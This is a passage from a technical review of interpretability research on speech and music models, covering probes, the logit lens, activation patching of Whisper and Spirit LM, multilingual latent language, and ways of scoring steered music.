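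A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the property the probe detects. Glazer and colleagues trained one to recognise bad transcripts from the decoder's vector at the end-of-text token. They call these transcripts hallucinations but selected them by word error rate, so the label covers ordinary recognition errors as well as invented text. On clean audiobook recordings, where Whisper makes few mistakes, even the worst transcripts may have only a few wrong words.

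| Model | LibriSpeech | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.2% | 83.6% |

All four figures come from layer 22. The researchers selected good and bad transcripts separately for each model, so the tests differed, and Qwen2-Audio's lower figures do not necessarily mean that it encodes its errors less clearly.

The size of the dataset is also uncertain. The preprint describes 150 transcripts without errors and 200 with the highest error rates, which makes 350, but calls this a 400-sample dataset. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 repeats the mistake. The reported accuracies suggest that there were 300 transcripts, split 70 to 30 between training and test data, because nearly all of them are multiples of 1/210 on the training data and 1/90 on the test data (93.3% is 84 out of 90, for example). If so, a single transcript changes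 the test accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and small differences between layers mean little.

The researchers checked that good and bad transcripts had the same distribution of lengths, so the first probe could not have told them apart by length. A second probe separated speech from other sounds with 100% accuracy in decoder layers 10 to 28, even though Whisper had written coherent words for both. This probe may have relied on the decoder's own text, because the phrases Whisper invents for traffic noise or music could differ in wording from real transcripts. Mohebbi and colleagues had already found that probes on a decoder with random weights can succeed by recognising the written words.

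### The logit lens in decoders that write text

The logit lens works on Whisper's decoder and Qwen2-Audio without changes, because both produce text tokens. Glazer and colleagues applied it to 100 recordings in each of six languages. The probability of the token the model eventually chose stayed low until around layer 20 and then rose steeply. Whisper tended to reach its saturation layer earlier than Qwen2-Audio, but Qwen2-Audio gave the chosen token a higher probability on average.

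The definition of the saturation layer requires the top candidate to stay the same from that layer through the last, but the printed formula gives the first layer whose top candidate matches the final one, even if the candidate changes in between. If the top candidates in five successive layers are "lice", "rice", "lice", "rice" and "rice", the definition gives layer 4 and the formula gives layer 2. Studies that report saturation layers should therefore specify which they calculated.

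Early layers need particular caution, because a high probability under the lens does not necessarily mean that the model has already chosen its output. In Whisper's first decoder layer, the lens gives its top token a probability of 1, which then drops sharply within a few layers. Whisper uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into tokens, so the lens may be returning the token that the decoder has just received.

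The results also depend on the language. Whisper's curves were similar in all six languages, with slightly higher probabilities for English and the lowest for Chinese. Qwen2-Audio favoured the chosen token much earlier in English and Chinese than in the others. *Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) examined Whisper's candidate tokens during decoding and found that in languages with more training data, the correct token was more likely to rank first and the probabilities were less spread out.

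In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied the lens beyond transcripts, to questions about the speaker's gender, the language, the emotion and the animal making a sound. They gave three audio-language models, including Qwen2-Audio, a recording and a prompt ending in words such as "The speaker's gender is". At each layer, they compared only the possible answers. A layer's information score is the share of cases in which the correct answer ranked highest.

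The score generally rose with depth for questions answered correctly, but for those answered wrongly it peaked in a middle layer and then fell. By definition, the score in the last layer must be 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, but the earlier peak suggests that later layers sometimes discard a correct answer.

To summarise where an answer becomes available, the researchers calculated a critical layer:

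s_ℓ = max(0, I_ℓ − 1.2/N),  ℓ* = Σ ℓ s_ℓ / Σ s_ℓ

Here I_ℓ is the information score of layer ℓ, and N is the number of possible answers. Attributes with earlier critical layers tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.75 for one model, DeSTA2. The correlations for the other two models were −0.92 and −0.88 after the researchers excluded gender, but neither was statistically significant with gender included.

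The formula itself may produce some of this relationship, because low accuracy alone can make an attribute look as if it emerges late. With five possible answers, only scores above 0.24 count. If an easy attribute scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at layers 10, 20 and 30, its critical layer is 25.6. A hard attribute that rises over the same layers, but only from 0.21 to 0.24 to 0.27, has a critical layer of 30 because only its last score counts.

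Yang, Ho and colleagues supported their readouts with an intervention that prevented the last prompt token from attending to the audio. In most cases, the token's information score fell sharply. The preceding words, including "gender" or "emotion", did not contain enough information for the answer, so the model still needed the audio. In a second experiment, they took DeSTA2's vector from the layer where wrongly answered questions had scored highest and added it five layers later. Accuracy on animal sounds improved by a relative 16.3%. This was the hardest task for any of the models, with an average accuracy of 18.7%, so the gain amounts to about three percentage points.

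### The Encoder Lens

The Encoder Lens passes the output of an intermediate encoder layer to the decoder. Glazer and colleagues applied the encoder's final normalisation first, because the decoder otherwise tended to produce incoherent text. They tested the method on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese.

Up to about layer 22, Whisper mostly produced nothing or a punctuation mark. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes produced a fluent sentence that began like the recording, then diverged from it. One speaker says "Yes, I need repose" and goes on to describe a troubling day, but the decoder's output from layer 26 was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Repetition loops began at layer 27 and affected about 60% of recordings. Correct transcripts appeared only in the last two layers.

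Qwen2-Audio gave correct transcripts from its last five encoder layers, but from earlier layers it often wrote "Kids are talking by the door", a sentence from a well-known set of emotional speech recordings. The sentence appeared at least once for 390 of the 400 test recordings, whatever their language. Glazer and colleagues suggest that the model reproduces memorised training data when its input is unclear.

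The Encoder Lens shows when a particular decoder can use a layer's output and what that decoder does with unfamiliar input, but the resulting texts should not be read as the content of the layers. The researchers report that Qwen2-Audio uses a frozen copy of Whisper's encoder, so the two decoders received essentially the same intermediate vectors, yet one produced nothing and the other produced text about children at a door. The probes had also recovered gender, accent and word category from layers where Whisper's decoder produced only punctuation.

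A small adapter trained for each layer would reduce the mismatch by converting the layer's vectors into the form the decoder takes as input. But the adapter could learn part of the task itself, which is also a weakness of probes.

### Speech tokens that turn into words

Some newer models read and write speech as discrete units, which are numbered codes derived from HuBERT's vectors. The codes have no readable meaning, but models trained on interleaved speech and text also have a text vocabulary, so the logit lens can project their intermediate layers onto text tokens. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* applies the logit lens to models based on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 that are trained only to predict the next token, not to transcribe speech.

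In a model with 28 layers, speech codes dominated the readout in the first two layers and the last two or three, while text tokens dominated in between. These text tokens often matched the words being spoken. For the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the readout also included "London", which was not in the prompt.

The study checked this result in two other ways. The latent lens compares a speech vector with the average vectors that the same model produces for written words. A linear probe learns to predict the word from the vector. The table shows how often each method recovered the word being spoken and the word after it, in 282 synthesised prompts and in 2,100 natural recordings.

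| Method | Current word, synthesised | Current word, natural | Next word, synthesised | Next word, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
| Latent lens | 68.1% | 40.3% | 41.2% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 89.4% | 30.6% | 57.4% |

The measure is lenient because it counts a word as recovered if it is among the top ten candidates at any layer and any position within the spoken word. A word spread over ten speech tokens therefore has 280 chances to be counted. Other words of similar frequency scored much lower under the same rule, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

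The readable text often builds up as the speaker pronounces the word. "Kingdom" first appears as "king", and "Pakistan" as "pack". Some errors persist, such as "line" for "lime". Across its examples, the study found no consistent order between transcribing a word and predicting the next one in text.

The effect depended on training. When interleaved data made up one or two thirds of the training tokens, the logit lens recovered about 49% of current words in the study's own Llama models. Recovery was 3.8% for a model trained on speech and text without interleaving, and 5.8% for one that also started from random weights instead of a pretrained text model. Surprisingly, recovery fell to 2.7% when interleaved data made up five sixths of the training tokens. The study used only the logit lens for this comparison, so that last model may still encode the words in directions that its output matrix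 doesn't use, which a probe could test.

Models with more readable transcripts also did better at choosing true statements over false ones in speech (rank correlation 0.70). The same training might improve both, so the correlation does not show that the text helps the models recall facts, and the study makes no causal claim.

### Codec tokens and music theory

In MusicGen, the logit lens would return only EnCodec's code numbers, and a researcher would have to turn these into sound and listen. As with the Encoder Lens, the sound would partly reflect how EnCodec's decoder responds to unusual combinations of codes.

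Probes avoid the problem because the researcher supplies the labels. In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) built SynTheory, a collection of synthetic clips labelled for tempo, time signature, notes, intervals, scales, chords and chord progressions. They probed MusicGen and an earlier generator, OpenAI's Jukebox, and recovered these concepts from the models' internal vectors. Probe performance varied with layer and model size.

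Synthetic clips have exact labels and can vary one concept at a time, which is rare in real recordings. But any model that reproduces a chord as sound has to store the chord's pitches in some form, so researchers need to compare a probe that identifies the chord with one trained on ordinary acoustic features.

### English in the middle layers

In multilingual text models, the lens returns readable words, but they may be in a language that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, whose training data was about 90% English. In one prompt, the model has to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. The final layer correctly favours 花, but the middle layers favour "flower".

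Many tokens belong to several languages ("an" is a word in English, French and German), so the researchers chose words whose language was unambiguous. These included 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. On translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English translation received much probability in the first half of the network. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70.

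Most of Llama-2's intermediate vector has no effect on the lens's scores, so Wendler and colleagues don't conclude that the model translates into English, reasons in English, and translates back. Suppose the vector is (1, 0.5, 4), and the output matrix represents "flower" as (2, 0, 0) and 花 as (1, 1, 0). The lens gives "flower" a score of 2 and 花 a score of 1.5, so the English word ranks higher. The vector's largest entry, 4, affects neither score, but later layers can still use it, for instance to store the target language.

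They measured how close the vectors lay to the directions of real output tokens, relative to a typical token. The figure was only about 20% while English dominated and rose to 30% when Chinese took over. They propose that the middle layers work with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English in training.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argued in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that English plays a stronger role. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, then checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the readout before the word itself. The English equivalent appeared first for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages. Nouns and verbs appeared in English more often than grammatical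 words such as *du* or *le*. A Dutch word such as "water" is not evidence either way, because it is spelled the same in English.

Schut and colleagues also steered models towards a topic in another language, and found that directions calculated from English sentences worked better than directions calculated from that language. This is stronger evidence than a readout because steering changes the output. But English directions would also be effective if the model used concepts that are shared across languages but biased towards English.

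A later comparison found that the answer depends partly on the instrument. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three readouts to the same internal vectors, in up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- the ordinary logit lens;
- the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to make each layer's vector resemble the final one;
- a cluster model, which learns where vectors from texts in each language usually lie and finds the most likely language for a new vector.

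The ordinary lens gave the most weight to English. The other two favoured the language of the task, and the gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model tested, all three gave English little weight. How much English appears therefore depends on both the model's training and the choice of method.

None of the three readouts can serve as the standard for the others. Training pushes the tuned lens towards the final answer, so it can hide an English stage that exists, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The cluster model learns from the language of the input and may keep detecting it after the network has started representing something else. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so the disagreement cannot show which readout is right.

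The tokens that the logit lens decodes from intermediate layers can't always be assigned to one language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied it to models that reason in Japanese, but had to group the tokens into English and non-English because Japanese and Chinese share many characters.

Interventions support at least part of the English-first account. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching on Gemma 3 4B and found that a default towards English takes effect before the content of the sentence does, and that the model settles on the target language after both. The claim that a model defaults to English output is narrower than the claim that it reasons in English. The top token in a middle layer shows which word the output matrix would favour if the network stopped there, before the remaining layers have run.

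### Romanised words in late layers

For languages written in non-Latin scripts, the lens sometimes shows a further stage. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2 to translate the French word *porte* ("door") into Hindi. The answer is दरवाज़ा, or *darwaza* in Roman letters. Between layers 20 and 29, the readout occasionally contained pieces of *darwaza* before the Hindi script appeared.

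They then counted such pieces with a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers of Gemma-2 9B. Romanised forms appeared in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. At the start of a word, they appeared in at most about 1% of cases in any layer. For the last piece of a word, the share rose to as much as 20% in most languages. The counting rule could somewhat inflate the 20% figure, because any ending of the romanised word counts as its last piece, and an ending as short as "a" can appear for other reasons.

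Saji and colleagues suggest that romanisation serves as a bridge between concepts and native script. In a patching check, they took the internal vectors for a word in a Hindi-to-Italian translation prompt and inserted them into a prompt with a different word. They did this once with the Hindi in its own script and once in Roman letters. The probability of the inserted word's Italian translation followed almost the same curve across layers in both cases, with a KL divergence below 0.01.

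The check shows that the model extracts much the same meaning from an input word in either script. The bridge hypothesis is about how the model generates words, and the experiment did not involve the romanised pieces in the late layers. Those pieces could be a necessary step in generating the native spelling, or a by-product of Roman and native spellings having similar output vectors. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment could suppress the romanised tokens' directions in those layers and measure whether the model can still generate दरवाज़ा.

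## Interventions inside speech models

Probes and vocabulary readouts cannot show whether a speech model uses the information they detect, so researchers also change its internal vectors while it runs. The main method is activation patching, which in text models compares prompts that match position by position. With recordings, researchers must first decide what to patch in, which frames correspond, and how many to replace at once.

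### Choosing a reference input

Glazer and colleagues used white noise for one of their two patching experiments. They mix a component's output on the recording under study, a_orig, with its output on the reference input, a_ref:

ã = (1 − α) a_orig + α a_ref

If one entry of the vector is 2 on the recording and 6 on the noise, the patched value is 4 for α = 0.5 and 6 for α = 1. The formula allows any positive α, so α = 2 would give 10, a value that neither input produced. Because the patch puts a disruptive vector into the run on the recording, it tests whether the component is necessary for the output, not whether it is sufficient.

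In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) replace the audio with a silent clip of the same length. The silent clip produces the same number of audio tokens, so the written prompt that follows keeps its position. They also argue that silence removes the relevant information without pushing the model into unusual states.

A second real recording is closer to the landmark prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes patching a sound classifier using recordings of a vacuum cleaner and of rain. During the run on rain, the researcher replaces one feed-forward output at a time with the corresponding output from the vacuum cleaner run and checks whether the prediction changes. This works well for steady sounds, because one second of rain is much like the next, but speech lacks this regularity.

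In *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models*, Modica and Landin (2025) kept the recording and disturbed only one phrase, a name, by adding random noise to the vectors of its speech tokens.

| Reference | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Works with any recording | Changes words, speaker and room at once, and is unlike speech |
| Silence | Keeps the number of audio tokens | The model may have a default answer to silence |
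| Another recording | Is a normal input | Words fall on different frames |
| Noise added to one phrase's vectors | Keeps every position aligned | The vectors may be unlike any real input |

### Aligning frames and patching spans

Whisper pads every recording to 1,500 encoder frames, so code that combines vectors from any two recordings runs without an error. But frame 400 may fall in the middle of a word in one recording and in a pause in the other.

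Modica and Landin needed to know which speech tokens carried the name in each prompt. They ran a version of HuBERT that estimates the probability of each character at each frame. An alignment algorithm then found the most likely path through the known transcript, on which every frame either stays on the current character or moves to the next. This gave a start time s₁ and an end time s₂ for each word. With r speech tokens per second, the word's tokens run from

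⌊r s₁⌋ to ⌈r s₂⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding down and up. At 25 tokens per second, a name spoken between 0.50 and 1.13 seconds covers tokens 12 to 29. The rounding can take in the edge of a neighbouring word. The formula also assumes a constant rate, so it would fail with a tokeniser that merges repeated codes.

The number of frames patched matters as much as their position. If a researcher corrupts all 19 frames of a word and restores one, the other 18 still carry the corrupted version, and the output may not change. Shen and colleagues had the same problem with feature attribution and reduced it in their word-based task by silencing whole words. The equivalent in patching is to restore all of a word's frames together.

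Modica and Landin instead restored one token at a time and then combined the results by word. This also took a lot of compute, because their spoken prompts averaged 63 tokens and their written ones 10. In a 32-layer model, restoring every token at every layer takes about 2,000 patched runs for an average spoken prompt and 320 for a written one. Patching by word would bring the two numbers close together.

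### "White lice" and "white rice"

Glazer and colleagues used white noise to study transcripts in which context overrides sound. They synthesised 700 sentences in which the speaker says an unlikely word that resembles a likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". When a model wrote the likely word, they patched the components of its encoder and decoder with vectors from noise. A sentence counted as restored if the model then wrote the spoken word.

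| | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual errors in 700 sentences | 153 | 251 |
| Restored by patching | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored through the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Restored through the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

Noise in the encoder often improved transcription, although one would expect it to do the opposite. Glazer and colleagues therefore conclude that the encoder carries expectations about context and is a source of the error.

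The table does not support such a definite location. The encoder and decoder rows add up to more than the total, so many sentences appear in both. For Whisper, 130 + 126 − 136 = 120 sentences could be repaired through either the encoder or the decoder, 10 only through the encoder and 6 only through the decoder. For Qwen2-Audio, the numbers are 142, 29 and 5.

The overlap also suggests that a sentence counted as a success if any one patch worked. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, so there are 64 possible patches, not counting single heads. If each patch independently had a 3% chance of restoring the word, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.97⁶⁴ = 86% of sentences. Real patches are not independent, but an 85% rate is clearly possible even if no component matters much by itself. The success rate of the best single layer, measured on sentences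 not used to choose it, would be more informative.

A small disturbance can correct a word when the model's choice is close. Suppose the speaker said "lice", but the text written so far raises the logit of "rice" by 3, while the sound raises the logit of "lice" by 2. The model writes "rice", and any patch that moves the difference by more than 1 towards "lice" corrects the transcript. The preference for "rice" comes entirely from the decoder's text, but a patch in the encoder could still remove the error by changing the evidence from the sound.

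Glazer and colleagues patched only the sentences with errors, where changing a word could fix the transcript but was unlikely to make it worse. They did not apply the same patches to the other 547 sentences as a control. A patch that removes a bias towards likely words should leave a correct "lice" unchanged, whereas one that only disturbs close decisions between words should change some correct instances of "lice" to "rice". Sentences in which the speaker really says "white rice" would be a second control.

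White noise is probably also too far from speech, since it was among the non-speech sounds that the same study's probes separated perfectly from speech. A vector taken from noise may favour particular words instead of simply removing information, because Whisper often produces text from non-speech audio. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) ran Whisper-large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city sounds, and the model produced text for 99.97% of them. For 55.2% of the clips, the text was "so". Repeating the experiment with silence and with unrelated speech would show how much of the result depends on the noise.

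### Repetition loops

Whisper sometimes writes the same word or phrase hundreds of times, for example after a speaker says "hey" ten times. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese utterances that tend to cause such loops. Their reference was a clean recording that Whisper transcribes without repetition. They patched or ablated the outputs of self-attention, cross-attention and the feed-forward network in each of the decoder's 32 layers.

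Patching cross-attention in layer 23 resolved 76% of the repetition loops, and layer 18 resolved another 13%. Self-attention and feed-forward interventions had no measurable effect. Within layer 18, head 13 alone suppressed repetition by 78.1%.

This is better evidence of a location than the "white lice" result. Intervening on one layer stops the loops in most utterances, while similar interventions elsewhere in the decoder do nothing, so disturbing the decoder is not enough by itself. The 78.1% figure for the single head is less reliable. It does not correspond to a whole number of the 102 utterances, so it may measure the amount of repeated text or come from a subset, and it is not directly comparable with the 76%. Head 13 is also one of 640 cross-attention heads in the decoder, and the best of that many candidates on a small set will usually look somewhat better than it is.

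A test on new utterances, with randomly chosen heads for comparison, would settle this. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) reports a similar test on models that combine images and text. On 500 held-out examples, it ablates the heads identified as driving hallucination, then the same number of random heads in five separate draws. Ablating the identified heads reduced hallucination, while ablating random heads left it near its normal rate.

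Glazer and colleagues suggest that developers could suppress such errors without degrading core performance, but they give no word error rate for patched runs on ordinary speech. Wang and colleagues measured both the reduction in invented text and the word error rate on ordinary speech. They numbered the decoder's self-attention heads from 0 to 19 and treated each number as one head across all 32 layers, so three of their "heads" are 96 individual heads. The table shows the effect of masking these heads or retraining them on noise paired with empty transcripts.

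| Change to Whisper-large-v3 | Clips of city sounds with invented text | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 masked | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 masked | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

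Retraining the whole decoder reduces invented text the most, but the resulting model can no longer transcribe speech. Similarly, making the decoder stop after a few words would end every repetition loop but cut off the transcript. The effects of masking individual heads also do not simply add up, since masking a fourth head brought back some of the invented text. Steering the encoder, rather than intervening on decoder heads, also greatly reduced invented text in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026).

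It is unclear why cross-attention controls the loops. Glazer and colleagues measured the length of the attention output vectors during a loop. In layer 18, the cross-attention output started large and then declined, while the self-attention output stayed large. They propose that the decoder first loses its alignment with the audio, and that self-attention then keeps the repetition going. But a patch from a different recording does not restore alignment with the right audio, and zeroing cross-attention would weaken that alignment further. The intervention shows that the loop depends on the cross-attention outputs, which may carry something that sustains it. Patching in vectors from the same recording, taken just before the loop began, would test the proposed explanation more directly.

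### The dispute over context in Whisper's encoder

The conclusion that Whisper's encoder carries context seems to contradict the French homophone study, in which Mohebbi and colleagues found that Whisper determined grammatical number mainly from the text its decoder had already generated. The two studies differ in model size, task and method.

Model size may be the reason. Mohebbi and colleagues tested the base, small and medium versions of Whisper, which have at most 24 encoder layers, while Glazer and colleagues used the large version, which has 32. But the two encoder-only models in the homophone study have the same depth and width as Whisper-medium's encoder and did use the cue, so an encoder of that size can carry grammatical context. Whisper-medium's encoder may not need to, because a decoder follows it. Only a test of the large version on the same homophones would show whether more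 layers lead Whisper's encoder to use the cue.

The two studies' tasks differ more sharply. *Livre* and *livres* sound the same, so the encoder can represent the sound correctly and leave the spelling to the decoder. "Lice" and "rice" sound different, but an encoder that has learned which sounds often follow "white" might represent an unclear *l* as an *r*. That would be a use of context, though it requires neither grammar nor meaning. The homophone study also used only correct transcripts, while the patching experiment used only errors. Whisper could rely on its decoder when transcription succeeds and still make some of its mistakes in the encoder.

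The homophone study has the stronger design because it changed the cue itself, either in the audio or in the written text, whereas patching with noise does not isolate a cue. The existing results are therefore compatible. The decoder handles number agreement in the smaller models, and the encoder of the large model may or may not contribute to contextual errors.

The homophone design would also work for "white lice". A researcher could replace "white" with a neutral word in either the recording or the text the decoder has generated, leaving the other unchanged.

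| "White" in the recording | "White" in the written text | Result if the encoder supplies the context | Result if the decoder's text supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Replaced | "rice" | "lice" |
| Replaced | Kept | "lice" | "rice" |

If both replacements weakened the preference for "rice", both parts would contribute.

### Factual recall in Spirit LM

Comparing speech with text inside one model avoids differences in architecture and training. Modica and Landin did this with Spirit LM, which Meta built by adding HuBERT's speech codes to the vocabulary of the text model Llama 2 and continuing its training on interleaved speech and text. They asked whether a spoken question activates the same mechanisms for recalling facts as a written one.

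They used 1,209 prompts such as "Windows Media Player is developed by", for which the answer is "Microsoft", and synthesised a spoken version of each. The answer was always text. In the corrupted run, they added noise to the vectors of the subject, here "Windows Media Player", with three times the normal spread of those vectors. They then restored one component at a time from the clean run. If P is the probability of the right answer,

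total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect measures how much the answer depends on the subject, and the indirect effect is how much of the total effect a single component can restore.

Spirit LM gave the right answer within its first five tokens for 73.86% of the written prompts but only 11.00% of the spoken ones. The researchers traced the 754 prompts selected because the model answered them correctly in writing, and then 70 selected because it answered them correctly in speech.

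| Model and input | Prompts | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, written | 754 | 51% |
| Spirit LM, written | 754 | 49% |
| Spirit LM, spoken | 754 | 1.9% |
| Spirit LM, spoken | 70 | 16.9% |

For written prompts, Spirit LM and Llama 2 gave almost the same results. Restoring the last token of the subject had a strong effect in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers, and restoring the last token of the prompt had a strong effect in the upper layers. Training on speech had left this mechanism intact. For spoken prompts, there was still an effect around the end of the subject, but it was far weaker and spread over more layers. The thesis concludes that speech has no recall mechanism of its own and only partly activates the one for text. It does not establish whether the weak transfer comes from the added noise, errors in aligning speech with text, or the limits of discrete speech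 tokens. The later paper, *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech in Multimodal Language Models?* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026), does not settle the cause either, but suggests that a likely one is a gap between the model's vectors for speech and text, which may differ in size even if they point in similar directions.

The choice of prompts explains part of the difference. Across the dataset, Spirit LM gave the right answer an average probability of 1.76% after hearing the prompt, so corrupting the subject could lower it by at most 1.76 percentage points on average. Most of the 754 prompts ask for facts that the model could not recall from speech. The 70 prompts are a fairer sample but a small one, and an accuracy of 11% would have yielded 133.

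The indirect effect in speech is small even relative to the total effect, so low probability does not fully explain it. The plots for feed-forward networks on the 754 prompts use logarithmic scales that reach about −2 for written input and −8.6 for spoken input. If these are natural logarithms, the largest effects are about 0.14 and 0.0002, and the best restoration recovers more than a quarter of the total effect in text but only about 1% in speech. This gap could arise simply because the experiment restores one token at a time. A written name has a few tokens, whereas a spoken one may have 15 or 20, and restoring one leaves the rest corrupted. Showing that the mechanism itself is weaker in speech would require restoring whole spoken words.

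Two other details make speech look different. The last token of a spoken prompt is a marker that makes Spirit LM continue in text. It had a strong effect in every component, but Modica, Landin and colleagues left it out of the averaged results because it carries no factual content. In written prompts, the second strong effect appears at the last token, so the exclusion removes the position where a matching effect in speech would be easiest to find. The synthetic speech was also imperfect. When they transcribed the prompts with the small version of Whisper, the word error rate was 19%, which they attribute partly to proper nouns. Many of the subjects in the experiment are proper nouns.

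Spirit LM may also be an unusually weak case. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* tests whether the logit lens can recover the answer to a spoken prompt before the model gives it. In the strongest Llama-based model, the right answer was among the top ten text candidates at some layer in 41.6% of cases. The test only read the model's internal states and did not change them, but the result makes that model a better candidate than Spirit LM for tracing recall from speech.

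### How audio reaches the written prompt

Questions about the sound itself avoid the problem of missing knowledge. Chen and colleagues asked five audio-language models about the animal, emotion, gender or language in a recording, the same kinds of question that Yang, Ho and colleagues asked. The models were DeSTA2, DeSTA2.5, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Mistral's Voxtral. Each prompt listed the possible answers, then gave an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

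The clean run used the recording and the corrupted run used silence. Chen and colleagues then copied vectors from the clean run into the corrupted one, only at the positions of the written prompt. Their recovery rate is the normalised score from the Eiffel Tower example, calculated with probabilities instead of logits.

In the first experiment, they patched all the written tokens at one layer to measure whether those tokens already held enough information from the audio for the model to answer without it. In the two DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In the two Qwen models, it stayed near zero in the early layers and rose steeply between about layers 18 and 31. In Voxtral, it peaked much earlier for emotion and gender.

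Every such curve has to rise from 0 to 1. Patching the written tokens before the first layer changes nothing, because they are identical in both runs, and patching them after the last layer restores the answer completely, because the answer then depends only on the final written token. The depth at which the curve rises is informative, and it differs between models.

Chen and colleagues interpret the late rise in the Qwen models as a sign that these models process sound and text separately through most of their layers. They suggest that developers might save computation by treating the early layers as text-only. The experiment does not establish this, because written tokens could take in part of the answer from the audio at layer 10 and need more at layer 20. A patch at layer 10 would then recover nothing, since the later layers would get only silence from the audio positions. The early layers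 also update the vectors at the audio positions, which the patches did not change. Patching those positions layer by layer would show whether the later layers depend on these updates.

In the second experiment, they patched one written token at a time. Recovery was highest at the last token in all five models. This is again partly inevitable, since the answer comes from that position. But restoring most earlier tokens recovered little, so the information seems to arrive late in the prompt. The attention-blocking experiment of Yang, Ho and colleagues also suggests this.

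The one exception to the pattern was in the middle layers, where the tokens that list the possible answers also had an effect, for animals in the Qwen models and for languages in DeSTA and Voxtral. Chen and colleagues propose that naming an option causes the model to collect matching information from the audio. They suggest monitoring this activity to detect guesses, which would first require showing that the activity is weaker when the model is wrong. They cannot test this with their data because they excluded recordings on which the model answered incorrectly.

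They also excluded recordings for which the model gave the right answer after silence. All silent clips are nearly the same input, so a model may well give them all the same answer. If it always answers "male", this rule removes every recording of a man, and the results for gender describe only women. With two possible answers, the rule could discard about half the data. Using a recording of a speaker of the other gender as the reference, instead of silence, would keep both halves and give the model a definite wrong answer to start from.

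## Interventions inside music generators

Music generators have no correct output to check against, unlike a patched speech recogniser, which can be checked for whether it writes the right word. Researchers who change a music generator's internal vectors must therefore first decide how to tell whether the music changed as intended and whether it got worse. In *Exploring the inner mechanisms of large generative music models*, Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues (2024) asked whether simple interpretability techniques for text could be used on MusicGen at all. Most later work has used steering, and its results depend heavily on how the music is scored.

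### Scoring a change in music

A classifier used to check whether an instrument is present may share the intervention's blind spots. Koo and colleagues score each time step with the same kind of probe that supplies the steering direction, so they compared their success rate with four outside instrument recognisers. Average rank correlations with the recognisers ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and the correlation with human listeners was 0.58. For continuations of a recording that the probes scored low, listeners heard the instrument 39% of the time, compared with a probe-based success rate of 17%. The two scores partly measure different things, since drums that play only in the last three of ten seconds count as 30% for the probes but as "present" for a listener.

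Audio-text similarity is more flexible. A model such as CLAP turns a clip and a description, such as "jazz", into vectors and measures how close they are. Joe, Harshith and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering* that CLAP may respond to traits that accompany a genre, such as timbre and tempo, instead of the genre itself.

Damage to the music is usually measured with a Fréchet distance, which compares a whole set of generated clips with a reference set. An encoder turns each clip into a vector, and the distance grows when the two sets differ in their average or their spread. If the encoder gave one number per clip, and the numbers followed bell curves with means m and spreads s, the score would be

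(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

If every clip in a set were flawless but two units brighter than the reference, the distance would be 4. Successful steering can therefore raise the distance even when nothing sounds wrong. One ruined clip among a thousand, however, barely changes it.

Listener ratings avoid these problems but are coarse. In the test by Koo and colleagues, continuations scored 3.35 out of 5 without steering, 3.34 with their method and 3.28 with a cruder method, with margins of error of 0.10 to 0.11. Yet the two methods differed clearly in Fréchet distance. Either the damage was too small to hear, or a single rating of overall quality cannot detect it.

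### Steering selected attention heads

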